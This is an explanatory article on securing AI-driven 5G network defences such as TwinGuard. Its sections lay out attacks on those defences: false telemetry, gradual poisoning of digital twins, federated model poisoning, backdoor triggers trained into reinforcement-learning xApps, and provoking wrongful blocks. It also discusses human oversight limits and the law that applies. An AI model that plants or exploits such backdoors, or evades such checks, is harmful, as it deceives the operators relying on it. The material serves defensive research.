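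StormShield defends against a different flood, but it is a useful comparison because its results are so detailed.

| Requirement | TwinGuard, from Surrey's announcement | StormShield, from Giustini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled attacks | Two kinds of flood | Signalling storms from one or two attackers |
| Explicit action | "Blocked", with no method given | Refuses connection requests that match the attacker's signal |
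| Detections and false alarms | No counts | One missed attack in 12 in three of five scenarios, none in the other two; no false alarms |
| Time until the action takes effect | Under 100 ms, with no start or end point given | 91 ms with one attacker and 122 ms with two, from the start of the attack |
| Legitimate service lost | Not reported | The only legitimate phone blocked in 17% to 25% of runs |
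| Changing ordinary load | Not reported | Not tested with a crowd of real phones |

TwinGuard clearly meets the first requirement and partly meets two others. Gupta and colleagues may well have measured more than the university publicised.

StormShield does much better, though its test was favourable in some ways. The attacker was easy to pick out by signal strength because its radio stood close to the base station with nothing in between, which made its signal noticeably stronger than the phone's at any of eight positions. The other clue, timing advance, was almost the same everywhere in the building.

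The most worrying StormShield result is that the defence sometimes stopped a legitimate phone from connecting. In another experiment, the team tried to connect the phone from five places while two attackers were active. The base station stayed up, but the phone connected on the first attempt only 80% of the time on average, and 60% at the worst spot with one of the radios. Without the equivalent figure for TwinGuard, it is unclear whether its fast blocks protect customers or disconnect them.

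### Were the attacks "sophisticated"?

Surrey's announcement calls the attacks that TwinGuard stopped sophisticated, which is a stretch for a subscription flood. Liu and colleagues crashed a base station this way in their *VOTA* experiments and remark on how simple the method is. A handover flood can take more skill, particularly if the attacker has to imitate a base station, but it is still an attempt to overwhelm the network with volume.

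Sotiris Moschoyiannis, who led the study, says in the University of Surrey's longer release that attackers "probe, adapt and escalate" in ways that traditional defences can't handle. To test a defence against such an attacker, researchers would need one that changes its behaviour after each block, perhaps by slowing down or switching to another xApp. The announcement says that the attacks "included" the two floods, so there may have been others, but it doesn't describe any that adapted. Giustini and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work and leave stealthy attackers, who complete authentication and vary their transmission power to avoid detection, for future research.

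The best-known recent intrusions into phone companies were not flooding attacks. Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that hackers tied to China had broken into several telecom companies, stolen customers' call records, intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. A later advisory from American and allied agencies described how such intruders used known flaws in routers and then altered the routers to keep long-term access.

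These intruders needed the network to keep working. A twin that predicted the number of handovers or subscription requests would probably have detected nothing unusual, because spying on call records doesn't change either number. A 100-millisecond response time would also make little difference to an intrusion that goes unnoticed for months.

Even an attacker who wants to cause an outage may not use a flood. In December 2023, hackers cut off service to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, which had about 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been inside the company's systems for months and had wiped thousands of virtual servers.

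The tests have no bearing on intrusions like Salt Typhoon's, though someone who reads that an AI system has neutralised sophisticated attacks on 5G could easily think of them. TwinGuard protects the signalling of the radio network, and Salt Typhoon's targets were elsewhere, so it would be unfair to criticise TwinGuard for failing to stop attacks it wasn't built for.

### Work since the announcement

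The Surrey team planned to try TwinGuard in larger networks but doesn't appear to have published any results from them yet. Nine months is a short time to build a bigger testbed, run the experiments and get a paper through review, so the lack of results isn't a bad sign in itself.

Members of the group have published related work. *Service-oriented Attention HAPPO for xApps Coordination in Digital Twin Enabled AI-RAN* (He, Shojafar and Tafazolli, 2026) uses reinforcement learning and a digital twin to coordinate several xApps on one network. They point out that keeping xApps synchronised in real time adds communication and delay, which limits how far such a system can grow. The paper isn't about attacks, but TwinGuard's agent would face the same problem if it shared a controller with other apps.

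The ORAN-TWIN project has also produced security research. Its *News & Videos* lists two 2025 papers co-written by Shojafar, one on detecting floods of traffic with explainable AI and the other on using a digital twin to counter attacks on machine learning in open networks. Both came out before the TwinGuard announcement, and neither is a follow-up to TwinGuard.

The same page describes an energy-saving xApp demonstrated in a simulated network with 6 radio units and 20 mobile users. TwinGuard's tests may have been larger or smaller. A single commuter train can carry several hundred phones, so a simulation with 20 users could not reproduce the burst of legitimate handovers that a detector most needs to recognise.

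## How could the defence itself be attacked?

A news aggregator's summary of the University of Surrey's announcement included a warning that relying on automated models opens new routes of attack and requires human control. The warning's origin is unknown, because the summary named no expert and the university's own release does not contain it. But named researchers have given similar warnings.

The ORAN-TWIN project, in which Surrey is a partner, lists two new security problems that come with adding a digital twin to an open network. An attacker can send the twin false data, or change the weights (the learned numbers inside its model) during an update. Liang and Zhang also warn that AI complicates the security of open networks, and list malicious data injection among the threats.

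Imtiaz Karim, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Dallas, is developing security tools for future mobile networks. In *Securing Wireless in AI Environment*, an article about the project, gHale (2026) writes that AI could help networks detect threats, but that giving it a bigger role in critical functions also creates vulnerabilities. Karim's quoted remarks are more general, but he includes attackers who "exploit AI tools" among the threats that networks must withstand. His team is working on machine learning that detects intrusions and on ways to protect the AI systems themselves.

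The warning is reasonable but vague. How much it matters for a system like TwinGuard depends on what access an attacker would need and whether anyone has made the attack work. No published study appears to have attacked TwinGuard itself.

| Route of attack | What the attacker needs | Closest system on which researchers have shown it |
|---|---|---|
| False telemetry | Control of a cell's reports or of the link that carries them | Traffic-steering xApps on real controller software, with a simulated radio network |
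| Poisoning the twin | A way to add traffic slowly, or a place among twins that train together | Twins that forecast traffic, using records from Milan |
| Hidden trigger | A hand in training the agent, and a way to send the trigger later | A reinforcement learning xApp on a network emulator with radio hardware |
| Provoked response | A way to make innocent users look hostile | None found |

The hidden-trigger experiment comes closest to TwinGuard because its target was also a reinforcement learning agent. But that agent allocated radio capacity and had no role in security.

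### False telemetry

An agent that relies on telemetry can make bad decisions even if nobody has tampered with the agent. In the earlier example of a flood on an ordinary evening, an attacker who also controlled the cell's reports could lower the reported count from 75 handovers a second to 45. The gap would fall from 4.4 to 0.6, and the flood would look like normal traffic.

Encrypting the E2 interface stops an outsider from altering reports on the way to the controller. It doesn't help if the base station itself sends false reports, because its credentials are valid.

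Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues tested this case in *Rogue Cell* (2025). Their attacker is an operator that shares a network with others and wants more revenue. When an operator can't serve one of its customers' phones, it pays the company that does, so a cell that attracts more phones earns more. The targets were xApps that predict the service quality each phone would get from nearby cells and then order a handover to the best one.

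The team connected a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving phones to the O-RAN Software Community's controller. One cell sent false reports about its performance. The attacker chose the false values by training a substitute for the network's prediction model and using it to find small changes that would raise the forecast. The attacker had to know which steering method the network used, but didn't need to break into the controller.

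The cell served an average of 4.27 phones when its reports were accurate and 10.61 when they were false, about two and a half times as many. The paper describes this as 248.5% greater, but the increase is 148.5%; 248.5% is the ratio of the two numbers. One neighbouring cell's average fell from 14.34 phones to 8.21. The network's own software ordered the extra handovers, so a check on whether the commands were authentic would have found nothing wrong.

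Reinforcement learning agents are vulnerable too. Balakrishnan, Arvinte and colleagues (2024), mostly at Intel, attacked an xApp that decides which cell each phone should use. According to a summary by Aizikovich and colleagues, manipulated measurements cut coverage by up to 50% and jamming by up to 25%. Training the agent on manipulated examples made it more robust.

An attacker may not need a base station. Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation*, also consider phones that produce manipulated signals, causing an anomaly detector to misclassify them.

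An xApp's speed gives it some protection, though not much. In *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, Khoja (2026) compared two ways of altering an app's inputs. Calculating a new change for every input was sometimes too slow, and the xApp made the right decision first. Preparing a single change in advance and reusing it was more effective. Two common defences failed to stop the attack but forced the attacker to make larger changes: adversarial training, which includes manipulated examples in the training data, and defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first one's outputs. Larger changes should be easier to detect, so these defences may still be worth having in a system with a separate detector.

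### Checking the reports

A phone that leaves one cell normally turns up in another, so a false report from one cell tends to conflict with genuine reports from its neighbours. Aizikovich and colleagues built a detector, MARRS, that uses this context. For each cell, one neural network compresses the recent measurements into a short summary. A second network tries to reconstruct the measurements from that summary and the average of all the other cells' summaries. Both networks learn only from genuine data, so they reconstruct genuine reports well and false ones badly. If the reconstruction error is above a set limit, MARRS marks the report as untrusted.

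MARRS caught all the false reports in the test and was right 99.2% of the time, but about 4% of its alarms were false. Those figures imply that roughly 18% of the test data was malicious and that about 1% of the honest reports set off an alarm. Attacks on a real network would be far rarer, so most alarms could be false. Judging several time windows together removed the false alarms, but the detector then missed some attacks and would take longer to respond.

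MARRS would probably also perform worse as the attacker gained control of more cells, because the "context" would then be partly false. With two dishonest cells, the attack did more damage to the neighbour, whose average load fell to about half its normal level.

Alimohammadi and colleagues included a telemetry check in their multi-layer framework, published in a journal in January 2026. Their detector is an xApp that receives telemetry reports first, checks each phone's recent measurements for signs of tampering, and stores the reports in a database for other xApps. The operator decides what happens to suspicious data. In the example policy, the framework drops all suspicious data, alerts an administrator if the deviation is moderate or large, and blocks the base station if the deviation is large.

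This design would be a poor fit for a system as fast as TwinGuard. It assumes that most reports arrive about once a second, and it lets the most time-sensitive xApps skip the check and read the raw telemetry. TwinGuard has to act within 100 milliseconds, so it would be an obvious candidate to skip the check, which would leave it with no protection from false reports. If it waited for the check instead, the framework's delay of up to 80 milliseconds could use up most of that time.

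The framework's message inspector looks for patterns from known attacks, so it would not catch a report that gives 45 handovers instead of 75. The team tested it with patterns from 100 known attacks, using four base station units and 12 cells. Two of the units were malicious, and half of the messages they sent contained an attack pattern.

### Using a twin to check the inputs

*Detecting and Mitigating Adversarial Machine Learning in Open RAN Using Digital Twin*, a 2025 paper by Soleymani, Eslamnejad, Shojafar and Tafazolli that ORAN-TWIN lists, uses a twin to catch manipulated inputs. Their design may differ from the version described here.

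Software compares a cell's reported telemetry with the twin's prediction, as in ordinary attack detection. It can also run the agent on each and compare the decisions. If the two sets of inputs are almost identical but the agent blocks an xApp in only one run, there is good reason to look more closely, because manipulated inputs often contain small changes that push a model just over the boundary between two decisions. This isn't proof of manipulation, since a genuine measurement can also fall near that boundary.

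The check works only if the twin has information the attacker can't alter. If the twin's only data on a cell comes from that cell's reports, it will adjust to the false ones and its predictions will soon match them. An operator could compare the reports with the core network's records, since the core redirects a phone's data when a handover is complete. But fake handovers that fail never reach that stage, so the twin would also need reports from neighbouring cells.

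TwinGuard's twin and agent both use live network data. The public description doesn't say whether any of it comes from independent sources, so it is unclear whether the twin would expose false data or be corrupted by it.

### Teaching the twin that an attack is normal

A twin has to adapt as the network changes, which gives an attacker a way to shift its predictions. In an invented example, the twin predicts 40 handovers a second, and once a minute it moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the latest observation. An attacker adds one more fake handover a second every minute. The prediction rises as well but stays slightly behind, and the gap settles at:

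gap = rise per update ÷ share corrected = 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 handovers a second

After an hour, the network is handling 100 handovers a second and the twin is predicting about 90. With a standard deviation of 8, the gap is about 1.25 standard deviations, well below an alarm level of 3.

A detector that accumulates evidence would do better. Without random noise, the simplified running score described earlier would raise an alarm after about 23 minutes. The attacker could respond by slowing down until the gap was 0.4 standard deviations, where the score would no longer grow, but adding the same 60 handovers a second would then take just over three hours. So the detector doesn't rule out the attack, but it gives staff more time to notice it.

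A second, fixed baseline would help more. If the operator also compared the count with the usual figure for that hour over the past few months, 100 handovers against a normal 40 would be a gap of 7.5. This baseline would raise an alarm whenever the operator added a cell, so someone would have to approve each reset.

There don't seem to be any published tests of such a gradual attack on a network twin used for security. The closest evidence is an accidental result from the OpenTwin experiments, in which the correction filters absorbed two real changes in traffic before the drift detector could raise an alarm.

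Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested a more direct form of poisoning in *Securing Distributed Network Digital Twin Systems Against Model Poisoning Attacks*. In the system they studied, every base station has its own small twin that forecasts traffic. To keep its data private, each twin sends only its model weights to a server, which combines them into a shared model and sends it back to all the twins. The process then repeats.

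The team used real traffic records from 100 base stations in Milan and added 20 fake twins. The fakes had no traffic data and no information about how the server combined the weights. They received the shared model like any other participant and returned weights that pulled it towards a model chosen by the attacker.

The average forecasting error was 0.28 without an attack. With the fake twins, it rose to 100 for all eight existing ways of combining the weights. The identical figures suggest that 100 was a cap. The researchers' own defence, which discards weights that are unusually far from the average, reduced the error only to 72. That is better than the alternatives, as the paper argues, but it is still more than 250 times the normal error and too high for the forecasts to be used to run a network.

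A defence that has withstood every known attack can still be weak against a new one. Taking the median of the weights instead of the average withstood all five older attacks in the comparison but failed completely against the new attack.

Fake participants threaten TwinGuard only if several parties help to train its twin, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they do. A larger version that divided the work among many local twins would be exposed to this risk, and its operator would need to verify every contributor's identity before accepting its weights.

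### Hidden triggers in a supplied model

Training a good reinforcement learning agent is expensive, so an operator may prefer to buy one. A dishonest supplier could train an agent that works normally until a certain combination of measurements appears, and then takes a harmful action. This is called a backdoor, and the combination is its trigger. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so they are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

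In *How to Poison an xApp*, Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor into an agent that divided 50 blocks of radio capacity among three groups of users. They trained the agent on 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations on Colosseum, a large network emulator. They altered some of the training observations and rewards so that a trigger would make the agent give the broadband users only three blocks.

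The researchers tried two attack methods from earlier studies. TrojDRL almost never worked, while the success of SleeperNets depended heavily on how much of the training data it altered.

| Share of training observations altered | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | About 3% |
| 1% | 90–91% |
| 10% | 91–92% |
| 25% | 1–2% |

The drop at 25% is surprising, and the researchers aren't certain of the cause. One possibility they suggest is that with so much tampering, the agent never learns its job and always chooses the harmful action. An operator would notice this and reject the agent. A careful attacker therefore has a reason to alter less data, which also makes the tampering harder to find.

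The team then installed a poisoned agent on a working controller and triggered it after about 21 seconds. The broadband user's share fell from around 30 blocks to three, and the download speed fell by 87% on average. The test used only one phone, but it ran a live control loop with radio hardware, so the result is more convincing than one from recorded data alone.

The attacker needs access during training and again later to send the trigger, either by altering telemetry or through the controller's shared database. The researchers compared triggers made of plausible measurements with triggers made of impossible ones, such as a negative data rate, and found that both worked equally well. An operator can easily reject impossible values, but that check would not stop triggers made of plausible ones.

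Nobody has published a similar test on an agent that blocks attacks. In principle, such an agent could learn not to block a flood when the trigger appears, which would be harder to notice than a sudden drop in download speeds. Surrey's researchers designed TwinGuard's agent themselves, so the risk applies mainly to a future commercial version with components from other firms.

The multi-layer framework repeats its hash check while the xApp is running, using a new random number each time so that an altered xApp can't replay an old answer. The check wouldn't reveal a backdoor the supplier built in from the start, because the trusted copy would contain it too.

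### Removing the trigger from the telemetry

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) cleans the suspect agent's inputs and leaves the agent itself unchanged. Network measurements tend to move together. For instance, when a phone's signal improves, its data rate usually rises too. Normal telemetry therefore follows a limited number of patterns, and the method removes anything that doesn't fit them.

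In a simplified example, two measurements on a standard scale are always equal in normal operation. The true reading is (1, 1). The attacker adds a trigger of (+2, −2), which gives (3, −1). The closest point where the two measurements are equal is (1, 1), so the method removes the trigger and passes the true reading to the agent. If the trigger is (+2, +2) instead, the altered reading is (3, 3). The two measurements are still equal, so the method leaves the reading unchanged and the trigger reaches the agent.

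The real version uses eight measurements at each of 20 time steps, or 160 numbers, and keeps the 20 most important patterns. The team tested it against four kinds of backdoor, including TrojDRL and SleeperNets, on recordings from Colosseum. When they designed the triggers to lie entirely outside the normal patterns, the method restored all of the agent's lost performance in every case.

An attacker has no reason to follow that restriction. When the researchers removed it, the method still fully countered one of the four backdoors but recovered at most 22% of the lost performance for the other three. The accompanying alarm, which measures how much the method has removed, did little better than chance for two of those three.

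A neural network that learned to reconstruct clean telemetry did much better, recovering about 94% to 100% of the performance for all four. A small classifier also distinguished triggered telemetry from clean telemetry perfectly, but this is less useful in practice because the classifier appears to have learned from labelled examples of the triggers, which an operator with a suspect agent wouldn't have.

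The recordings treated as clean also have to be free of triggered data. In one comparison, Uddin and colleagues let triggered data make up 10% of the telemetry used to find the normal patterns, and recovery for one of the backdoors fell from 99.9% to zero. They have not yet tested the method on a live controller.

This method has a more basic problem when used to protect a system like TwinGuard. A security agent needs the unusual measurements that an agent allocating radio capacity can usually do without. A flood can push telemetry outside its normal patterns, so a filter that removes everything abnormal could remove the evidence of the attack. Giving the agent the original telemetry, along with a score for how much of it looks abnormal, would be safer, but the trigger would then reach the agent too.

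### Provoking the defence

An attacker might be able to cut people off without overwhelming the network, by making legitimate users look hostile so that the defence blocks them.

Tricking the defence into blocking innocent phones may need less access than any of the other routes. In the false base station attack described earlier, a transmitter causes nearby phones to attempt handovers that fail. If a defence blocks phones with repeated failed handovers, an attacker could use this transmitter to get them blocked. An xApp could be framed in a similar way if the defence identified it by the return address in a subscription request, because the controller that Balint and colleagues tested doesn't check that address.

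An attacker who can alter a base station's telemetry could also get the whole station blocked. The example policy from Alimohammadi and colleagues blocks any base station whose telemetry is far enough from normal. A blocked station's phones might stay connected, but the controller would no longer receive its reports or be able to manage it. The team left blocking switched off when they tested their message inspector, because it would have cut off the malicious base stations within seconds and ended the experiment. That was a sensible way to test detection, but the test couldn't show what happens when blocking goes wrong.

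No published experiment seems to have deliberately provoked an O-RAN defence, so this route is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because StormShield sometimes blocked the only legitimate phone even when nobody was trying to make it do so.

The length of each block has a large effect on the damage:

users cut off at any moment = new blocks per second × length of each block

If an attacker can frame two phones a second and each block lasts a minute, 120 phones are without service at any moment. With five-second blocks, only ten are. But short blocks let a real attacker return sooner. A reasonable compromise is to start with throttling or a short block, and to extend it only if independent evidence points to the same user. More failed handovers near the same false base station wouldn't count as independent evidence, because the attacker can produce as many as they like.

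Training could help if it included attackers who frame innocent users and penalised the agent heavily enough for blocking those users. Surrey hasn't said whether TwinGuard's training included such cases. Whatever the agent has learned, an operator could set a fixed limit on how many users it may cut off without a person's approval.

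## How can people keep control of a defence that acts faster than they can?

Limits on what a defence like TwinGuard may do have to be set before an attack starts, because nobody can approve an action within 100 milliseconds. People need about 250 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on. They can control the defence in advance, by setting those limits, or afterwards, by checking what it did and reversing it if necessary.

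Asking a person first would prevent some mistakes, but it would be slow. Suppose a flood exceeds a controller's capacity by 1,000 requests a second, and an engineer takes five minutes to read the alert and approve a block. The controller would reject about 300,000 requests in the meantime.

### Do attacks really outpace people?

Much of the public case for automatic response comes from people who sell security products. The Jerusalem Post's *AI-powered hacking demands response within minutes, cybersecurity experts warn* reports that Mo Cashman, chief technology officer of the security company Trellix, told a conference at Tel Aviv University in November 2026 that defenders should identify an AI-driven attack within 15 minutes, understand it within two hours, decide what to do within four hours and act within four to 72 hours. Yagub Rahimov, who runs the AI security firm Polygraf AI, similarly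 warns in *AI expert warns ‘machine-speed’ cyberthreats may require faster defenses than human-led responses* (Sinkewicz, 2026) that coordinated groups of AI agents may move too fast for defences led by people, though he sees no need to panic.

Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, but Cashman's timetable doesn't justify blocking without approval in a tenth of a second. Fifteen minutes is 9,000 times as long, and a well-organised team can meet all of these deadlines. The better argument for instant action in a mobile network is that a flood can fill a queue quickly, but this applies only to fast floods. If an attacker takes ten minutes to build up, an engineer has time to look.

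Cashman also said that his team had sometimes begun a partial fix within 20 minutes because it had already set up the necessary tools with the client. This preparation saved time and still left the decision to people.

Caution matters most where the network carries emergency calls. In September 2025, a faulty firewall upgrade at the Australian operator Optus stopped hundreds of emergency calls from getting through, and the company later disclosed that some of the people affected had died. A security system that blocks the wrong phones could do the same kind of harm.

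Reserving some of a 5G cell's capacity for emergency requests would be safer than exempting them all from blocking. A phone's request to connect includes a reason, and one of the standard reasons is an emergency. The network hasn't authenticated the phone at that point, so an attacker could label every request in a signalling storm as an emergency. Handovers are easier to protect because the network has its own record of any emergency call in progress and can exempt that phone's handover from blocking.

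Doing nothing is also dangerous, since a flood that brings down a cell stops emergency calls too. This favours actions that are quick, mild and easy to undo.

### Deciding in advance

The operator can start by listing the actions that the defence may take on its own. A cautious list might let it throttle an xApp or delay a phone's repeated handovers, but require an engineer to shut down a cell or remove an xApp. Software outside the agent compares each proposed action with the list and discards any that aren't on it, so even an agent with a hidden backdoor couldn't shut down a cell.

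Zhang and colleagues mention an existing system, SafetyCopilot, that screens actions on the near-real-time controller against hand-written safety rules. A check like this can be very fast. Its main drawback is weaker protection, because if an unfamiliar attack requires an action the rules don't allow, the network has to wait for a person.

OpenTwin checks predicted outcomes instead, and the operator sets an error budget, the highest acceptable rate of wrongly approved actions. With budgets from 5% to 30%, wrong approvals occurred at about a tenth of the rate the budget allowed. If no proposed action passes, OpenTwin takes no action, so a security system would need a mild, fixed fallback, such as a rate limit.

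An operator can also cap how many users the defence may affect at once. If it may block only 50 phones at a time, a false alarm after a football match will cut off no more than 50 people at once. But an attacker with 500 compromised phones could keep using 450 of them. An attacker might even use decoys to fill the cap, so reaching it should alert an engineer. A simple count is too crude for xApps, because a controller may run only a few of them, and losing the one that manages handovers could matter more than losing all the others.

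Automatic actions can also expire after a set time unless the system or a person renews them, so a mistake at 3 a.m. doesn't last until somebody notices it in the morning. The attacker gets another chance each time a block ends, but very little of the attack may get through. If the defence takes 80 milliseconds to respond and each block lasts 30 seconds, a persistent flood gets through about 0.3% of the time. With one-second blocks, that rises to about 7%.

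### Thirty seconds for a suspicious xApp

The controller in the earlier invented flood can process 200 subscription requests a second and queue another 100. The ordinary xApps together send 50 a second. In this example, the defence may throttle any xApp to 20 requests a second for 30 seconds, but only an engineer may remove one.

Suppose first that the attack is real:

1. A hostile xApp starts sending 1,000 requests a second.
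2. The defence throttles it after 80 milliseconds and alerts the engineer on duty. By then 68 requests are waiting. Only 70 a second now arrive, so the queue clears in about half a second.
3. After 30 seconds the throttle ends. The xApp floods the controller again, and 80 milliseconds later the defence throttles it again.
4. The engineer gets to the alert after ten minutes. By then the cycle has repeated about 20 times, and the flood has got through for 1.6 seconds in total.
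5. The log shows that the xApp went back to 1,000 requests a second every time the throttle ended. A restart wouldn't explain that, so the engineer removes the xApp.

Now suppose the alarm is false. The controller has just restarted, and a legitimate load-balancing xApp is renewing its 300 subscriptions as fast as the controller will accept them. This would normally take about two seconds, but the defence mistakes the burst for an attack and throttles it, so it takes about 15. During the extra 13 seconds, the xApp has incomplete measurements and may leave some phones on a crowded cell, but the base stations keep running and nobody loses their connection. All the subscriptions have been renewed by the time the throttle ends. The engineer finds the restart in the log and closes the alert.

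The alternative is to let the defence remove a suspicious xApp immediately:

| | Throttle for 30 seconds at a time | Remove at once |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack | Flood gets through for 1.6 seconds over ten minutes | Flood gets through for 0.08 seconds |
| False alarm | Load balancing impaired for 13 extra seconds | No load balancing for at least ten minutes |

For this attack, the throttle is the better choice because immediate removal prevents about a second and a half of flooding but risks ten minutes or more without load balancing.

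Even throttled to 20 requests a second, the hostile xApp could open 600 subscriptions in 30 seconds, as many as the patient attacker described earlier opened in ten minutes. The throttle therefore also has to limit the number of subscriptions an xApp can hold to what it normally needs. That limit would not affect the load balancer, which is only renewing subscriptions it had before.

Thirty seconds is also too short for an engineer to confirm anything, so the expiry serves as an automatic retest and the human decision comes later. The operator has to decide in advance what happens if no engineer responds. Repeating the throttle indefinitely is reasonable for an xApp. But the defence should let a blocked phone connect after a few repeats, because its owner may be trying to call an ambulance and an attacker may have provoked the block.

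### Trials, fallback and logs

Before the defence goes live, the operator can run a trial in which the defence only recommends actions. Engineers then count how many of those recommendations would have affected legitimate users. The network gets no extra protection during the trial, which could last for months.

A trial also can't show how phones or attackers would react to a block, because no block takes effect. A real flood is unlikely during the trial, so engineers would have to stage their own attacks on test cells to measure detection. After that, the operator could enable one action at a time, starting with the mildest.

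Keeping the system in this mode permanently, with a person approving every action, would be hard to staff. At the 864 false alarms a day used earlier, spending five minutes on each would take 72 hours, or nine eight-hour shifts. Tired reviewers might well start approving everything, and their approval would then offer little protection.

The defence also needs something to fall back on when its twin becomes inaccurate, its telemetry stops or an engineer switches it off. Fixed rules, such as a cap on each xApp's requests, can act just as quickly, but they have the gaps described earlier. It is probably best to keep the basic rules running all the time, so that engineers can find faults in them before an attack. An attacker who can't get past the agent may try to force it offline, so any fallback to the rules alone should raise an alarm.

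Daniel Bernard, an executive at the security company CrowdStrike, told the Tel Aviv conference that his company had developed an AI "kill switch" that covers, among other things, the permissions of AI agents. In the same talk, he urged the West not to slow AI development. Switching off a network defence takes more care, because doing so during a flood attack removes any limits that were holding the attack back.

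Engineers need logs to find and correct a bad action, although logging doesn't prevent one. Each entry should record the measurements the agent received, the twin's prediction, the action, when it ended and whether later telemetry showed the expected effect. The system can write most of this after it acts, so logging needn't slow the response, but it takes storage and staff time. The logs should be stored where neither the agent nor an xApp can alter them.

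### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public mobile networks. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

TwinGuard would most likely fall outside this category. The Act's preamble excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity, and so do the Commission's draft guidelines, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald. The Act also exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, as TwinGuard currently does.

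A commercial version might be treated differently if it combined cybersecurity with other functions. Under the draft guidelines, an AI system can count as a safety component if it supervises another system that has a safety function. Adding load balancing alone shouldn't be enough, because the guidelines exclude systems that only optimise performance.

Even a high-risk system wouldn't need a person to approve each action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing such a system can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It requires confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it. A defence with action limits, an off switch and trained staff could plausibly meet the general requirement.

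No operator has to meet it yet. The high-risk rules for critical infrastructure were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text. Other parts of the Act already apply, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

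### UK duties and O-RAN specifications

UK law makes the operator responsible. The Communications Act 2003, as amended by the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, requires providers of public networks to take appropriate and proportionate measures to identify and reduce security risks and limit the damage if something goes wrong. Regulations made in 2022 add more specific duties, including monitoring access to the network's most critical functions and keeping the records for at least 13 months. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to 10% of its turnover.

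These duties would apply to a public operator that installed TwinGuard, but not to the university for developing it. The operator couldn't avoid responsibility by pointing out that software had made the decision.

A mistaken block could itself legally count as a security compromise, because the Act's definition includes anything that compromises a network's availability, performance or functionality. If an automatic defence mistakenly disconnected a whole town, the operator would probably have to report it to Ofcom, much as it would a successful attack. Ofcom's general conditions separately require providers to take all necessary measures to keep emergency services reachable.

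The specifications of the O-RAN ALLIANCE aren't law, although recognised standards bodies in Europe and North America have published its main security documents. An operator can make them a condition of purchase. The O-RAN ALLIANCE lists mandatory requirements that would bear on a system like TwinGuard if it ran as an xApp or formed part of the controller:

- The network must log anomalous events, with the time and the identity of the component that generated each entry. It must also protect the logs from tampering and restrict access to them.
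- It must raise alarms for abnormal use of resources, and support counters and alarms for detecting floods of traffic.
- AI models need protection against unauthorised changes and poisoned data. The list also includes explainable models, which could help an engineer to understand why the agent blocked something.

In 2025 the security group also strengthened its rules on when authorisation decisions expire. These rules cover permissions rather than defensive blocks, but they apply the same principle. An xApp's right to use a function would lapse unless the network renewed it, which limits how long an attacker could abuse a forgotten permission.

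The mandatory requirements don't include human approval of automatic actions, so an operator could buy a compliant system and still have to write its own rules on action limits, expiry and fallback.

Independent certification may not help much at first. The group is developing public test specifications so that outside laboratories can check products, but its plans for 2026 cover only the radio unit, the distributed unit and the management platform. They leave out the near-real-time controller, where a defence like TwinGuard would probably run.

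### Project AURA and private 5G

The UK's telecoms security duties apply to public networks, so they don't generally cover a private 5G network that a port or a power station runs for its own use. Project AURA is aimed at networks of this kind. Daws (2026), in *Project AURA targets security gaps in private 5G*, reported on 26 November that the £2.4 million project would develop an automated security layer for private 5G networks that combine equipment from several vendors and serve critical national infrastructure. (An earlier UK project with the same name, which UKTIN describes, is designing radio units and is unrelated.)

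AURA is meant to give network managers better visibility. This leaves them with a supervisory role and should help them notice a bad decision and find its cause. But they also need to be able to lift a block, so the security layer will need controls over which actions it may take and for how long.

Keeping control is in some ways easier on a private network. A port can list every crane and vehicle that should be on its network, and its engineers can decide in advance which of them the defence may never disconnect. But the port may have nobody on duty at night who understands the 5G system, so an action that needs confirmation could wait until morning. The default therefore matters more than it would for a national operator with a permanent control room.

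A European project, SHIELD-6G, aims for more automation. According to IEEE ComSoc's *SHIELD-6G with AI-native cyber threat intelligence platform to enhance cybersecurity*, its responses will trigger "with minimal human intervention", and its developers will stress-test the defences in a digital twin first. Those tests won't cover every real attack, so people should still be able to stop a response.

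A buyer of such a system will also want evidence from someone other than the seller. IoT Insider describes a 15-month UK project, the Assured 5G Technical Authority, that will independently test complete private 5G systems built from several vendors' parts. One useful test of an automated defence would be to replace its agent with a deliberately faulty one and check that the limits on the agent's actions still work.
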